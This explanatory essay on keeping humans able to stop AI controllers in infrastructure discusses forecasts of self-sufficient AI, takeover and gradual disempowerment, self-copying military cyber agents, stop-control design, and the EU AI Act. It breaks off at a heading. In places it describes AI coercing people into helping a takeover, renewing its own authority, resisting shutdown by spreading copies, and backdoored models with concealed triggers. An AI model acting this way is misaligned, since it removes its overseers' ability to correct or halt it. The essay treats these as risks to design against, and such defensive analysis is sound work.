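People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have much more capable systems in mind. They argue that companies and governments will give AI control of more and more of what people depend on. Some of these systems may pursue aims their owners did not intend, and may be able to hide this or resist correction. If nobody can intervene by then, the harm could be permanent.

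Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They argue that AI could contribute to any of these without being conscious or hostile. But they insist that each step needs its own evidence. Evidence that an AI could cause a terrible disaster does not show that everyone would die or that survivors could never recover.

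For now, AI depends on human labour, which is a strong reason to doubt that it could cause human extinction and survive. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon run out of fuel or break down, and the computers would stop.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, uses her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to turn this observation into a milestone for forecasters. Self-sufficient AI would have enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to copy itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to repair the grid and the buildings around them. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. A hostile AI would need to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or it would destroy itself too.

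Needing human labour is less of an obstacle to other kinds of takeover. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical work. It could also manipulate or coerce some of them into building what it lacked. She therefore warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions.

Cotra's thought experiment, in which a plague kills everyone, is an extreme version of the pandemic that utilities plan for. A power station that can keep running without its staff is a small step towards her milestone. An automated control room adds little to that progress, but robots that repaired power lines, and factories that built those robots without workers, would add far more. The extinction argument is therefore a weak objection to automatic relays and a much stronger one to removing people from repair and supply.

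### Ten years or fifty?

Forecasts of when AI could do without people differ by decades. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives a median of 50 years. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

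Much of the disagreement concerns robots. Lee argues that robots can dance but struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, because they lack the human hand's sense of touch and fine control. Cotra suspects that robots are limited mainly by their AI rather than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing kinds of robots much more useful.

Lee also emphasises repair. A million robots that each broke down once a week would need 52 million repairs a year, compared with 100,000 if each broke down once in ten years. A robot that works well in a demonstration may therefore be useless for replacing people if it creates more repair work than it performs.

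Manufacturing enough robots would also take time. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asks whether people should extrapolate if production starts to double every year. If production started at 10,000 robots a year, which is within her rough range for current production, and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year in just over 13 years. Reaching that rate in 10 years would require production to grow about 2.5-fold every year. But AI might need fewer robots than that, and Cotra also considers another route, in which very intelligent AI develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

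They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI to do much of this work because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

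Lee's best evidence comes from products that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere. This is good evidence about how fast businesses adopt robots when human workers are often cheaper, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI can do most of the engineering. Cotra's forecast depends on AI progress carrying over into physical work, and neither Cotra nor Lee has a detailed count of the jobs people still do in making and powering chips.

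The number of people AI needs may matter more than the date. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Lee thinks it would still need about that many even if AI made all the decisions and workers took instructions through earpieces, because the work is spread across so many places. If a factory needs a mineral from Chile, for example, someone has to be at the mine. Cotra thinks the number could fall much further, and she argues that once it reached the thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced helpers could be enough for a takeover. A strike by tens of millions of workers could halt such a system, but a strike by 500 would fail if the system could find 500 replacements.

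People could lose this leverage without noticing. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing humans from any major sector of the economy would still stop its output entirely. A sector reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines alone could produce anything at all. At "parity", losing the AI would slow a sector more than losing the people, and at "supremacy" people would only get in the way. Companies would keep employing people well after adequacy because people would still be useful. A strike would then look as costly as ever, but it could no longer stop the work completely.

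### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI tried to take it. They call this gradual disempowerment. People influence institutions openly, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy.

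AI could weaken those needs one job at a time. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, whose governments draw income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens' taxes. These governments can give less weight to what citizens want.

Solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to protect people who had lost their jobs. But those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, so they couldn't put pressure on it by withholding them. If the police were also automated, they couldn't hope that officers would refuse to act against them.

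Rentier states are an imperfect guide to this future. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found oil. People could also notice the change and reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep real alternatives and the ability to change the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues don't show how close any country is to losing that ability, but they suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

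Automating one waterworks barely reduces workers' influence. But each company keeps the savings from needing fewer workers, while the loss of their influence is spread across society. Companies could therefore together produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

### Software that nobody can recall

Armies could deliberately build systems that are hard to stop. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) discuss AI agents that would plan and carry out cyber operations for a state without human direction. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one.

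They argue that physical weapons have a natural limit. A robot tank that escaped control would soon run out of fuel and ammunition or break down. Software needs no fuel and can copy itself. Once it had spread across many networks, defenders couldn't end the attack by cutting one cable or seizing one computer, and they might never be sure they had found the last copy.

A government might build such a system for resilience. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate if an enemy destroyed a government or cut it off from the internet. It could appeal to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders could leave Perimeter switched off in ordinary times, but a government might be unable to switch off an agent that had spread copies of itself around the world, even if the war had ended or the attack had been a false alarm.

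Dubber and Lazar take seriously the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work for long without supervision, but note that two simple computer worms that could not adapt caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. They concede that running a large model across scattered computers would be slow and difficult, but expect engineers to overcome this. They also doubt that a ban would be enough, because code is easy to hide and copy.

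The contrast between software and tanks is slightly overstated. A cyber agent doesn't need its own fuel, but the computers it occupies need people to provide electricity, cooling and repairs. People could in principle withhold these, but doing so would also shut down the hospitals, banks and waterworks that use the same computers and power lines.

Dubber and Lazar want infrastructure companies to divide their networks into separate parts and keep manual overrides and non-digital backups. A waterworks could then return to local human control while the network was unsafe. Given the evidence that unused skills fade, staff would also need to practise manual operation regularly.

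### Why most failures stay local

Most accidents never come close to a global catastrophe. The Taum Sauk flood injured a family and tore through a state park, but it did not spread to other dams. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that backup equipment, alternative suppliers, emergency services and technical experts can all contain a failure. A failure becomes a catastrophe only if connections between systems spread the damage and the barriers along the way also fail.

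A failure can also hinder the response to it. If a blackout disables the telephones, repair crews can't coordinate, so the blackout lasts longer and more telephones run out of battery power. Safeguards that look separate may fail together if they all depend on the same network.

A small calculation shows why containment matters so much. If each failed site causes R others to fail on average, and R is less than 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of

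1 / (1 − R)

failures. That is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the failures may continue until few sites are left. Crews who isolate a damaged substation lower R. A company that replaces them with reliable software might therefore have fewer initial failures but more large ones.

Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is most useful for identifying what has to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe. They give no probabilities and don't claim to have shown that one will happen. Their analysis also suggests that people contribute to safety far from the controls of the system that failed first.

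### A rule for weighing the person's value

A designer still has to decide whether a particular person makes a particular system safer. The following rule is this reference's own and does not come from the literature. Removing the person pays if

aC + mM > erL

- a is the yearly rate of outages caused by waiting for people, and C is the cost of each.
- m is the yearly rate of harmful interventions, and M is the cost of each.
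- e is the yearly rate of wrong automatic actions, and L is the cost of each if nobody stops it.
- r is the chance that a person stops a wrong action in time.

The left side is the harm that comes from having a person in the system, and the right side is the harm the person prevents. For an imaginary waterworks with a = 0.02, C = 100, m = 0.01 and M = 50, the left side is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 units of harm a year. If a well-practised operator stops half of the wrong actions, r is 0.5. With e = 0.01 and L = 1,000, the right side is then 5, so the waterworks should keep the operator.

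If the operator's skills fade through disuse until r is 0.05, the right side falls to 0.5, and removing the operator seems justified. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Waiting and harmful interventions | Wrong actions nobody stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised operator (r = 0.5) | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Neglected operator (r = 0.05) | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
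| No operator | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Removing the neglected operator saves 2 units a year. Restoring the operator's skills would save 4.5, less the cost of training, so training is the better choice if it costs less than 2.5 units a year. A company that compares only the last two rows would use its own neglect as a reason to remove the operator.

A low r can result from neglect or from a lack of time. In the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, r was near zero because operators could not have acted in time, however much they had practiced. Before using the rule, a designer should ask how high r could be with good training, displays and staffing. In this example, the operator is worth keeping if r can be raised above 0.25.

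The rule leaves out wages. If the operator costs 3 units a year, adding that cost to the left side raises it to 5.5 and reverses the first result. As with dismissing spare control-room crews, the gain would be financial rather than an increase in resilience.

It also works badly for refusals and strikes, because the answer depends on who fills in the numbers. A ruler who gives an unlawful order would count an officer's refusal as a harmful intervention, under m, while the people the order would have hurt would say the officer stopped a wrong action. A strike would count as an outage caused by waiting for people, even if it brought down a dictator.

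The rule doesn't fit irreversible losses either, because it treats a loss of 1,000 once a century as equal to a loss of 10 every year. That may be reasonable for a waterworks that can be rebuilt, but later savings can't undo extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Giving such a loss a very large L doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends almost entirely on a guess about e.

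Failures shared across sites are also left out. If 100 waterworks have separate faults, each with e = 0.01, about one will fail each year, and its neighbours can send water and engineers. If all 100 run the same software and share one fault, they may fail together once a century. The average number of failures is the same, but the second case is much worse because no neighbour can help.

The rates may be unknown, especially e for a new AI controller. Ten years without a wrong action would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 0.3 a year. With a practised operator, that rate would raise the right side from 5 to 150. Showing that the rate was below 0.01 would take about 300 years of faultless running at one site, or three years at 100 sites whose failures were independent. A major software update could make much of that record irrelevant.

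## Can a system run without people and still be stopped by them?

The owner of a new AI controller may wait years to learn how often it makes serious mistakes. Meanwhile, the owner can limit the damage from any one mistake and keep a way to stop the controller. Several designs attempt this without making the service depend on people around the clock, and most of them are older than AI.

### Fast reversible actions, slow consequential ones

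Sharma and Pursiainen propose "bounded autonomy", in which the machine acts freely within limits that people have set, and people keep the strategic decisions and those where an error would do serious harm. They argue that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. They report no trials, but a designer can apply their advice by asking how soon someone must act and whether anyone can undo the action.

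| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Needed within seconds | The AI acts alone, as when it adjusts a pump's speed | A simple rule acts, as when a trip ruins a chemical batch to save the vessel |
| Can wait minutes or longer | The AI acts and people review it later, as when it reschedules maintenance | A person approves first, as when a dam releases flood water |

Urgent, irreversible actions are the hardest to assign to people or machines, because people have no time to approve them and can't correct them afterward. Chemical plants leave such actions to safety instrumented systems, whose fixed rules engineers can test in advance.

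Small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Suppose a controller may raise the chlorine dose in a water supply by 1% a minute. After an hour the dose could be 82% higher, and some of the water would already have left the plant. The designer therefore has to limit both the size of each step and the total change from the last dose a person approved. Other actions are reversible only for a while. An aluminium smelter can lose power briefly without much harm, but after several hours the metal solidifies in its cells, and restarting them can take months.

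*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines the ability to intervene more exactly. Under its definition, an AI system is controllable if it shows its state well enough for someone to control it, and if it accepts and carries out that person's instructions. A waterworks with a stop button but no trustworthy chlorine reading meets only the second condition, because its staff wouldn't know when to press the button.

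TS 8200 treats any state in which a system can't receive or carry out instructions as unsafe, and lists interrupted communication as one cause. By this definition, a remotely run pumping station is out of control as soon as its link fails, even if the water is still good, unless someone on site can operate it. The definition is strict but apt, because the owner can no longer direct the station. TS 8200 is less strict about the "controller", which can be a person or another external agent, so a system could meet both conditions even if only another machine could stop it.

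Dividing authority this way takes a lot of analysis, since someone has to classify every action and revise the list when the plant changes. It also leaves people with the rare, difficult decisions, the problem Bainbridge described. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a constant stream of AI alerts can overload operators, so people may approve decisions carelessly if the system refers too many to them.

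### Limits the AI can't change

A list of permitted actions is little use if the AI, or someone who has hacked it, can rewrite the list. TS 8200 also warns that designers can't identify in advance every state a deep-learning system might enter. Both problems are reasons to use limits that work whatever the software does.

*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) describes three ways to build such limits. Lampe and Gold work at Idaho National Laboratory, which develops cyber-informed engineering, the practice of designing equipment so that a successful hacker can do little physical damage. Engineers can replace part of a digital control loop with a physical mechanism. They can combine digital and physical controls, for example by wiring a float switch in series with a pump's motor, so that the pump runs only if both the controller and the float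 switch allow it. Or they can add a physical boundary, such as a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure.

A boundary can be as simple as a small pump. Suppose a waterworks supplies 1,000 cubic metres an hour and needs 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, which takes 1 kg of chlorine an hour. If the dosing pump can deliver at most 4 kg an hour, software cannot raise the dose above 4 milligrams per litre, below the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5.

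At night, however, the flow might fall to 200 cubic metres an hour, and the same pump could then produce 20 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A doser driven by the water's flow would avoid this, because it adds less chlorine when less water passes. Neither device would prevent a dose of zero, so the waterworks would also need an independent alarm for too little chlorine.

Physical limits take little effort to run, but they do take effort to design. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that such limits scale poorly, because engineers usually have to fit each one to a particular situation. A limit can also be wrong from the start or become wrong later, as the faulty backups at the Taum Sauk reservoir showed. And a limit can't correct a controller that pursues a bad aim while staying within bounds. For example, a fuse protects a power line from overload, but it won't stop a controller from repeatedly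 cutting off power to a poor district.

### Hand controls on site

Many industrial motors have a switch marked Hand, Off and Auto. In Auto the controller runs the motor, in Off the motor stops, and in Hand it runs regardless of the controller's commands. The equipment can work unattended for months in Auto, yet anyone standing next to it can take over in a second. Lampe and Gold want emergency plans to make full use of this switch, with regular practice and written procedures.

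In November 2023, a group in Iran calling itself Cyber Av3ngers hacked equipment at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The utility switched to manual operation and kept supplying its customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory, this switch is easy for most American water systems because they are decades old and use analogue equipment. The laboratory expects the advantage to be temporary, because new systems rely on networked digital controls.

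On newer equipment, the switch may only send a request to the computer that someone is trying to bypass. An owner can check by turning the computer off and trying the switch. Many drives that control a motor's speed also now need a software tool to configure them, and an intruder could misuse that tool. Lampe and Gold suggest choosing a drive with small physical switches, or a simpler motor starter if the plant can do without variable speed. The simpler starter may waste electricity.

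Travel and staffing are the larger problems. Suppose a company has 60 unattended pumping stations and six technicians, and a technician needs half an hour to reach a station and switch it over. Stopping all 60 takes five hours, or ten if half the technicians are ill. Running them by hand is harder if each one needs somebody to stay and watch the gauges. Lampe and Gold therefore recommend manual modes that need very few people. A station might run one pump at a fixed speed and let the surplus return to the source through an overflow pipe. That wastes energy, but one technician could look after several stations.

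Even a good manual mode may not last through a long emergency. Wright (2023) describes exercises in restarting a power grid during a continuing cyberattack. The organisers assumed that manual operation was not a long-term option. The exercises did not test this assumption, but it is a sensible one for planners to make because staff need sleep.

### Authority that expires

In many countries, a train brakes automatically if its driver releases a pedal or fails to respond to a regular alert. An owner could apply the same principle to an AI controller by giving it authority that expires after a fixed number of days unless a person renews it. If the owner disappeared or lost their password, the AI would eventually stop without anyone having to find it.

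The length of the renewal period matters a lot in a pandemic. Suppose everyone who can renew a waterworks controller falls ill just after the last renewal and stays away for 60 days. With a 7-day period, the water stops after a week and stays off for 53 days. With a 90-day period, the water keeps flowing throughout, but a mistake that starts on the first day can continue for 60 days, or for 90 days if nobody ever comes back.

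The better choice depends on how often the controller goes wrong. If ε is the small chance that a lasting mistake begins on any given day, and people are away for D days, then the average number of days spent running wrongly is about

εD² / 2

With ε = 0.001 and D = 60, that is 1.8 days of running wrongly, compared with 53 days without water under the 7-day rule. The longer period is better unless a day of running wrongly does more than about 30 times as much harm as a day without water. If mistakes began ten times as often, this break-even ratio would fall below four. A town can hardly go 53 days without water, so a 7-day period that ends in a full stop is unacceptable for its waterworks. The same rule would suit an AI that only saves electricity by fine-tuning the pumps, because the pumps could return to fixed settings with little loss.

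Staff can also renew a 90-day authority every week, so that at least 83 days remain when an emergency begins and somebody still looks at the system weekly in normal times. However, this doesn't shorten the time a mistake could go unsupervised.

A better design lets different powers expire at different times. After 7 days without renewal, the AI might lose the power to install software or move far from its approved settings. After 30 days, it might hand over to simple local controllers that keep a basic service running. This protects the owner from the riskiest powers early while giving the AI longer to keep the water supply running. However, the local controllers have to work at the handover, and some of the equipment may not work after a month without staff.

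Having several people who can renew also helps. If each person has a 40% chance of being absent, and their absences are independent, the chance that all five people in a group are absent is about 1%. To keep their absences independent, the five should live and work apart, as New York's two control-room teams did in 2020. Neighbouring companies might hold renewal powers for each other.

A system that stops unless people renew its permission to run can shut down even when none of them are ill. On 6 December 2018, millions of customers of the British network O2 lost mobile data because a digital certificate in Ericsson's software had expired. People can also start approving a weekly renewal without checking the system, and an intruder who steals the renewal key can keep a bad system running. The clock and the key must also be out of the AI's reach, or the AI could renew its own permission.

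Expiry works best for powers that a service doesn't constantly need. Lampe and Gold give the example of a contractor with remote access to adjust a motor drive, whose connection should end when the job or the contract does. Ending it closes a route into the company's network without stopping the motor.

### Continue, hold or stop

A lost link forces a choice much sooner than an expired authority does. The designer can choose between three defaults.

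| Default | What the system does | Where it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keeps making decisions from local readings | Services that can't stop | A mistake grows and nobody can correct it |
| Hold | Keeps its last settings and makes no new decisions | Slow processes and short breaks | Conditions change and the settings become wrong |
| Stop safely | Goes to a harmless state | Equipment that is safe at rest and easy to restart | A cut cable causes an outage |

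Holding the last setting can be dangerous if it goes on too long, even though it seems the most cautious default. Suppose a pump is sending 500 cubic metres an hour to a reservoir when the link fails in the evening, and demand then falls to 300. The reservoir gains 200 cubic metres an hour, so if it has room for another 1,000, it overflows after five hours. A level switch on site would prevent this by turning the pump off when the reservoir is nearly full. The default would then be "continue", but under a rule simple enough for an engineer to test in an afternoon.

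Stored supplies give the designer more choice. If a town's water tower holds six hours of supply, the pumps can stop safely for a few hours while a technician drives out. A system can also move through the defaults in order. It could hold its settings for the first ten minutes, when most broken links recover, then switch to basic local control, and stop only if its own readings became unreliable.

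A system's default response to losing contact with its operators has to work in practice. Many civilian drones fly home when they lose their radio link, and military drones can follow a preprogrammed route. But in 2009, a US fighter shot down an American Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan because the drone was heading for the border and its operators had lost control of it.

An attacker who can cut the link between an AI controller and its human supervisors can also choose when the system's default response to lost contact takes effect. Cutting the link causes an outage if that default is to stop the service, and leaves the AI unsupervised with more authority if the default is to expand its powers. An AI controller should therefore gain no new powers when its link fails unless the service needs them to keep running, and it should keep the limits that applied under human supervision.

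### AI as temporary operator

Some services are too complicated for a level switch to control. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI act as a fallback operator while people are out of contact. They write that many AI systems now respond to a lost link by halting, waiting or rigidly following a preset procedure.

Their example is a port that people supervise remotely. Several container ships are approaching when the connection fails. If the port's AI halts, ships queue and waste fuel. If it keeps to the old schedule, it may ignore worsening weather or a ship that needs to dock urgently. A fallback operator could change the docking order, reroute ships and coordinate local machines until people reconnected.

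Jacobsen and colleagues think control should pass gradually to the AI and back. The AI would signal that it was taking on more authority and prepare people to resume control. It would mark decisions it had made on incomplete information, such as rerouting a ship without a current weather report. Afterwards, operators could review a log of its actions and adjust or override them.

This is a research agenda, and nobody has tested whether such an AI would do better than halting. The case for using one is strongest where delay is harmful and most actions are reversible. The operators can rearrange a queue of ships when they reconnect, but they can't undo a collision. The port could therefore let the AI choose the docking order but forbid it to send a ship into a closed berth or dock one in winds above a fixed limit.

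Logs can become unmanageable. If the AI makes one decision a minute during a 12-hour break, it leaves 720 entries. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each needs six hours to read them, while the port carries on working. The AI could pick out the important entries, but if it misjudged a situation, it may also misjudge which decisions were doubtful. A separate recorder should store the raw readings and commands, so that people can check a random sample and every irreversible decision.

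The handover also needs care. TS 8200 divides a transfer of control into two parts, one controller letting go of the control points and another taking them over. If the remote operator takes over before the AI has let go, the two may send the crane conflicting orders. If the AI lets go first, the crane may briefly have no controller. An unreliable link makes these problems worse, because control could pass back and forth many times an hour. The port could require the link to stay up for, say, ten minutes before the AI hands back control, and let operators take over sooner if they choose.

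The AI could also be left in control after the link is restored. If it has run the port well through several broken links, a manager may ask why people should take it back at all. Those breaks would have tested the AI for only a few hours at a time, with people returning soon afterwards to repair any damage, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform without people.

### Adding people to the grid

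After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, US senators wanted to know whether the American grid would be safer with more analogue equipment and more human operators. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018), a report on an early version of the bill, says that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did, and that the attack could have been worse.

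Senator Angus King's *King legislation protecting energy grid from cyberattacks* says the bill would examine replacing automated systems with "low-tech redundancies, like manual procedures controlled by human operators". A hacker in another country can't operate a hand-cranked switch without sending someone to the substation.

Congress passed the bill in December 2019 as section 5726 of a defence law. According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the section required a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, in partnership with energy companies. The 2018 version of the bill listed analogue and other non-digital control systems, purpose-built systems and physical controls among the technologies to evaluate. That version made participation voluntary, created no new regulatory powers, and authorised $10 million for the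 pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports.

The published results are mostly reference material. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022) describes two years of work by people from 35 organisations. They identified 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, designed model network layouts, catalogued more than 75 security standards and wrote a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. The department's account mentions no trial that put analogue devices or extra operators into a working grid and measured the effect. Such trials may have taken place in private, since the 2018 bill exempted information shared under the programme from disclosure, but the question that prompted the law has not been answered publicly.

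The strategy did lead to practical guidance. Cyber-informed engineering has 12 principles, which Lampe and Gold apply to automated plants. Engineers start from the worst physical consequences an intruder could cause and look for ways to prevent them. They remove features the plant doesn't need and make data read-only if nothing should write to it. They also plan for "A Day Without Automation" to learn which people, materials and equipment the plant would need. This exercise resembles the 72-hour test without AI, but Lampe and Gold use theirs to plan a design rather than to decide whether a company has passed.

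Most of this guidance accepts automation and tries to limit what a hacker could do with it. Digital sensors show why this is difficult. An old pressure sensor sent an electric current that rose with the pressure. A modern one may contain a processor, accept updates and connect to a network, so an attacker can change its readings. But the modern sensor also reports its own faults, which may prevent breakdowns that the old one would have missed. Engineers could keep one analogue sensor beside two digital ones so that an operator can notice when they disagree.

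By November 2025 the programme had reached state governments. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (2025) offers them a way to score grant applications and review new connections to the grid. Money is probably a better incentive than advice, because a utility pays for a hand switch now and may never need it. But without trials, officials can't tell how much a switch reduces the damage from an attack, or whether the extra staff would be worth their wages.

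### Stop controls in the wrong hands

Every design that lets people stop a service also gives attackers a possible way to stop it. In August 2023, saboteurs in Poland broadcast the emergency-stop radio signal for trains, halting about 20 near Szczecin. The signal was a short series of tones on an unencrypted channel, so anyone with a cheap transmitter could send it. The system was easy to use because any driver or signaller might need it in a hurry. Nobody was hurt, and traffic resumed within hours.

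People also stop systems by accident. In May 2017, according to British Airways' parent company, an engineer disconnected the power supply at one of the airline's data centres. The power then came back in an uncontrolled way and damaged equipment. The disruption affected about 75,000 passengers. A mistaken stop is much less serious if the system can restart cleanly, so an owner who adds a stop control should also test the restart.

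The objection is a good reason to protect stop controls, and sometimes to make them slower, but a poor reason to leave them out, because leaving them out wouldn't remove the danger. The hackers in Ukraine used the ordinary controls for opening breakers. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that attackers can also tamper with an AI model so that it behaves normally until a trigger activates a concealed "kill switch". If that system had no stop control, its owner would be unable to stop it, even though the attacker could.

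Putting the control on site, as with the fire pump, keeps out remote attackers but also legitimate operators who can't get there during a flood or a pandemic. An intruder who breaks in can still use it, though usually at only one site at a time. A company could keep the complete stop on site and give remote staff only a milder command, such as one that returns the AI to its last approved settings.

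Requiring two people to order a stop protects against a single mistake or traitor. In the table, each person has a 60% chance of being available, as in the worst pandemic that planners prepare for, and a 1% chance each year of wrongly ordering a stop through error, trickery or malice. The figures hold only if people act independently.

| Who can order a stop | Chance that enough people are available | Yearly chance of a wrongful stop |
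|---|---|---|
| One named person | 60% | 1% |
| Both of two people | 36% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five people | 99% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five people | 91% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of five people to agree to a stop is a good compromise here. It is more available than relying on a single named person and ten times less likely to produce a wrongful stop. But one convincing forged message could deceive two people at once, and a manager could pressure both. Finding a second person also takes time, so the arrangement won't work in emergencies that last seconds.

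The number of people needed to start or stop a system should depend on whether doing so wrongly would be worse than failing to do so. US missile crews need two officers to launch, because a wrongful launch would be catastrophic. For an AI that only improves a plant's efficiency, one person should be enough to switch it off, and two might have to agree to switch it back on. For a hospital's electricity supply, shutting off the power should require at least two people, but one could still disconnect the AI and leave the power on.

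A partial stop does less harm than a full one if it turns out to be unnecessary. Someone who suspects the AI can freeze its settings, slow its actions, limit it to giving advice or disconnect it from one district at a time. Operators will use these controls sooner than one that blacks out a city. Lampe and Gold prefer reduced operation to a shutdown during a cyberattack, because shutting down may give the attackers what they wanted. A waterworks could disconnect its network and supply less water under local control until engineers had cleaned its computers.

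Stopping sites in stages similarly gives staff time to cancel a mistaken command. If a command stops two of 20 pumping stations each hour, staff can cancel it before most customers notice. But if the stations are pumping contaminated water, the last ones will keep doing so for at least nine hours. The owner would need a faster command for that case and would have to guard it more closely.

A partial stop can also leave the harmful part running. If an AI has already written bad limits into the simple controllers meant to replace it, disconnecting the AI leaves those limits in place. The pumps would run on them until someone reloaded the old settings from a copy the AI couldn't alter.

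## Do current rules require a human who can intervene?

Several designs can keep a service running and still let people stop it, but they cost money, so a company may not adopt one unless a rule requires it. As of December 2026, the EU has detailed binding rules that mostly don't apply yet, while the United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance.

An imaginary water plant supplies a town of 40,000 people. An AI controller runs the pumps and sets the chlorine dose. Nobody works on site. An operator in a control room 80 km away watches this plant and several others, and the nearest technician is an hour's drive away. The town's tanks hold enough water for four hours.

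A rule could require the company to give the operator formal authority to overrule the AI, which the company could do by adding one sentence to a procedure. It could require a working stop control, which the company could demonstrate by pressing the button. Or it could require staff to have shown in a test that they can take over from the AI, which the company could prove only by switching the AI off and having them supply safe water before the tanks ran dry.

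### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state and places special duties on "high-risk" AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

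The provider, usually the company that develops the AI, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively whenever it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act qualifies all of this with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a particular system needs less.

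None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out. It is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. At the water plant, a human on the loop would probably be enough.

The water company, as the user of the AI, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the AI endangers health or safety, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. But the Act lets the company organise its own staff, and the article on users' duties sets no minimum number of operators or maximum response time. The Act requires tests of the AI before it goes on sale but only training for the operators.

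The Act also exempts critical infrastructure from an assessment of effects on fundamental rights that public bodies must carry out for most other high-risk AI. If a grid controller with a working stop button kept cutting power to the same poor districts, its owner would not have to do the assessment most likely to show why someone should stop it.

### Which controllers count, and from when

The oversight duty covers only AI that counts as a safety component. The July amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts the pumps only to save electricity would therefore usually fall outside the duty, but a controller that sets the chlorine dose should fall within it because a wrong dose could make people ill.

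Even that is open to argument. Guidance that the European Commission published 11 days before the amendment describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but "are not necessary for the system to function". The water company could argue that its controller is not a safety component because the plant can't run without it. That would be a perverse result, because the owner would escape the duty by depending on the AI completely. The amended articles are the better guide, since they include any AI whose failure would endanger health. The Commission was supposed to clarify the categories by 2 February 2026, but Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that its guidelines were still a draft when the amendment appeared in July.

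Conventional automation mostly falls outside the Act, which defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. A company could remove every operator from a plant run by fixed rules without breaching the oversight duty, even if those rules were as badly chosen as the settings on Spain's relays.

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, also delayed the duties for AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. AI built into products that already need outside safety certification, such as some machinery, has until 2 August 2028. A system already in use when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could install its controller in November 2027 and leave it largely unchanged for years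 without having to meet the new requirements.

### The EU resilience directive

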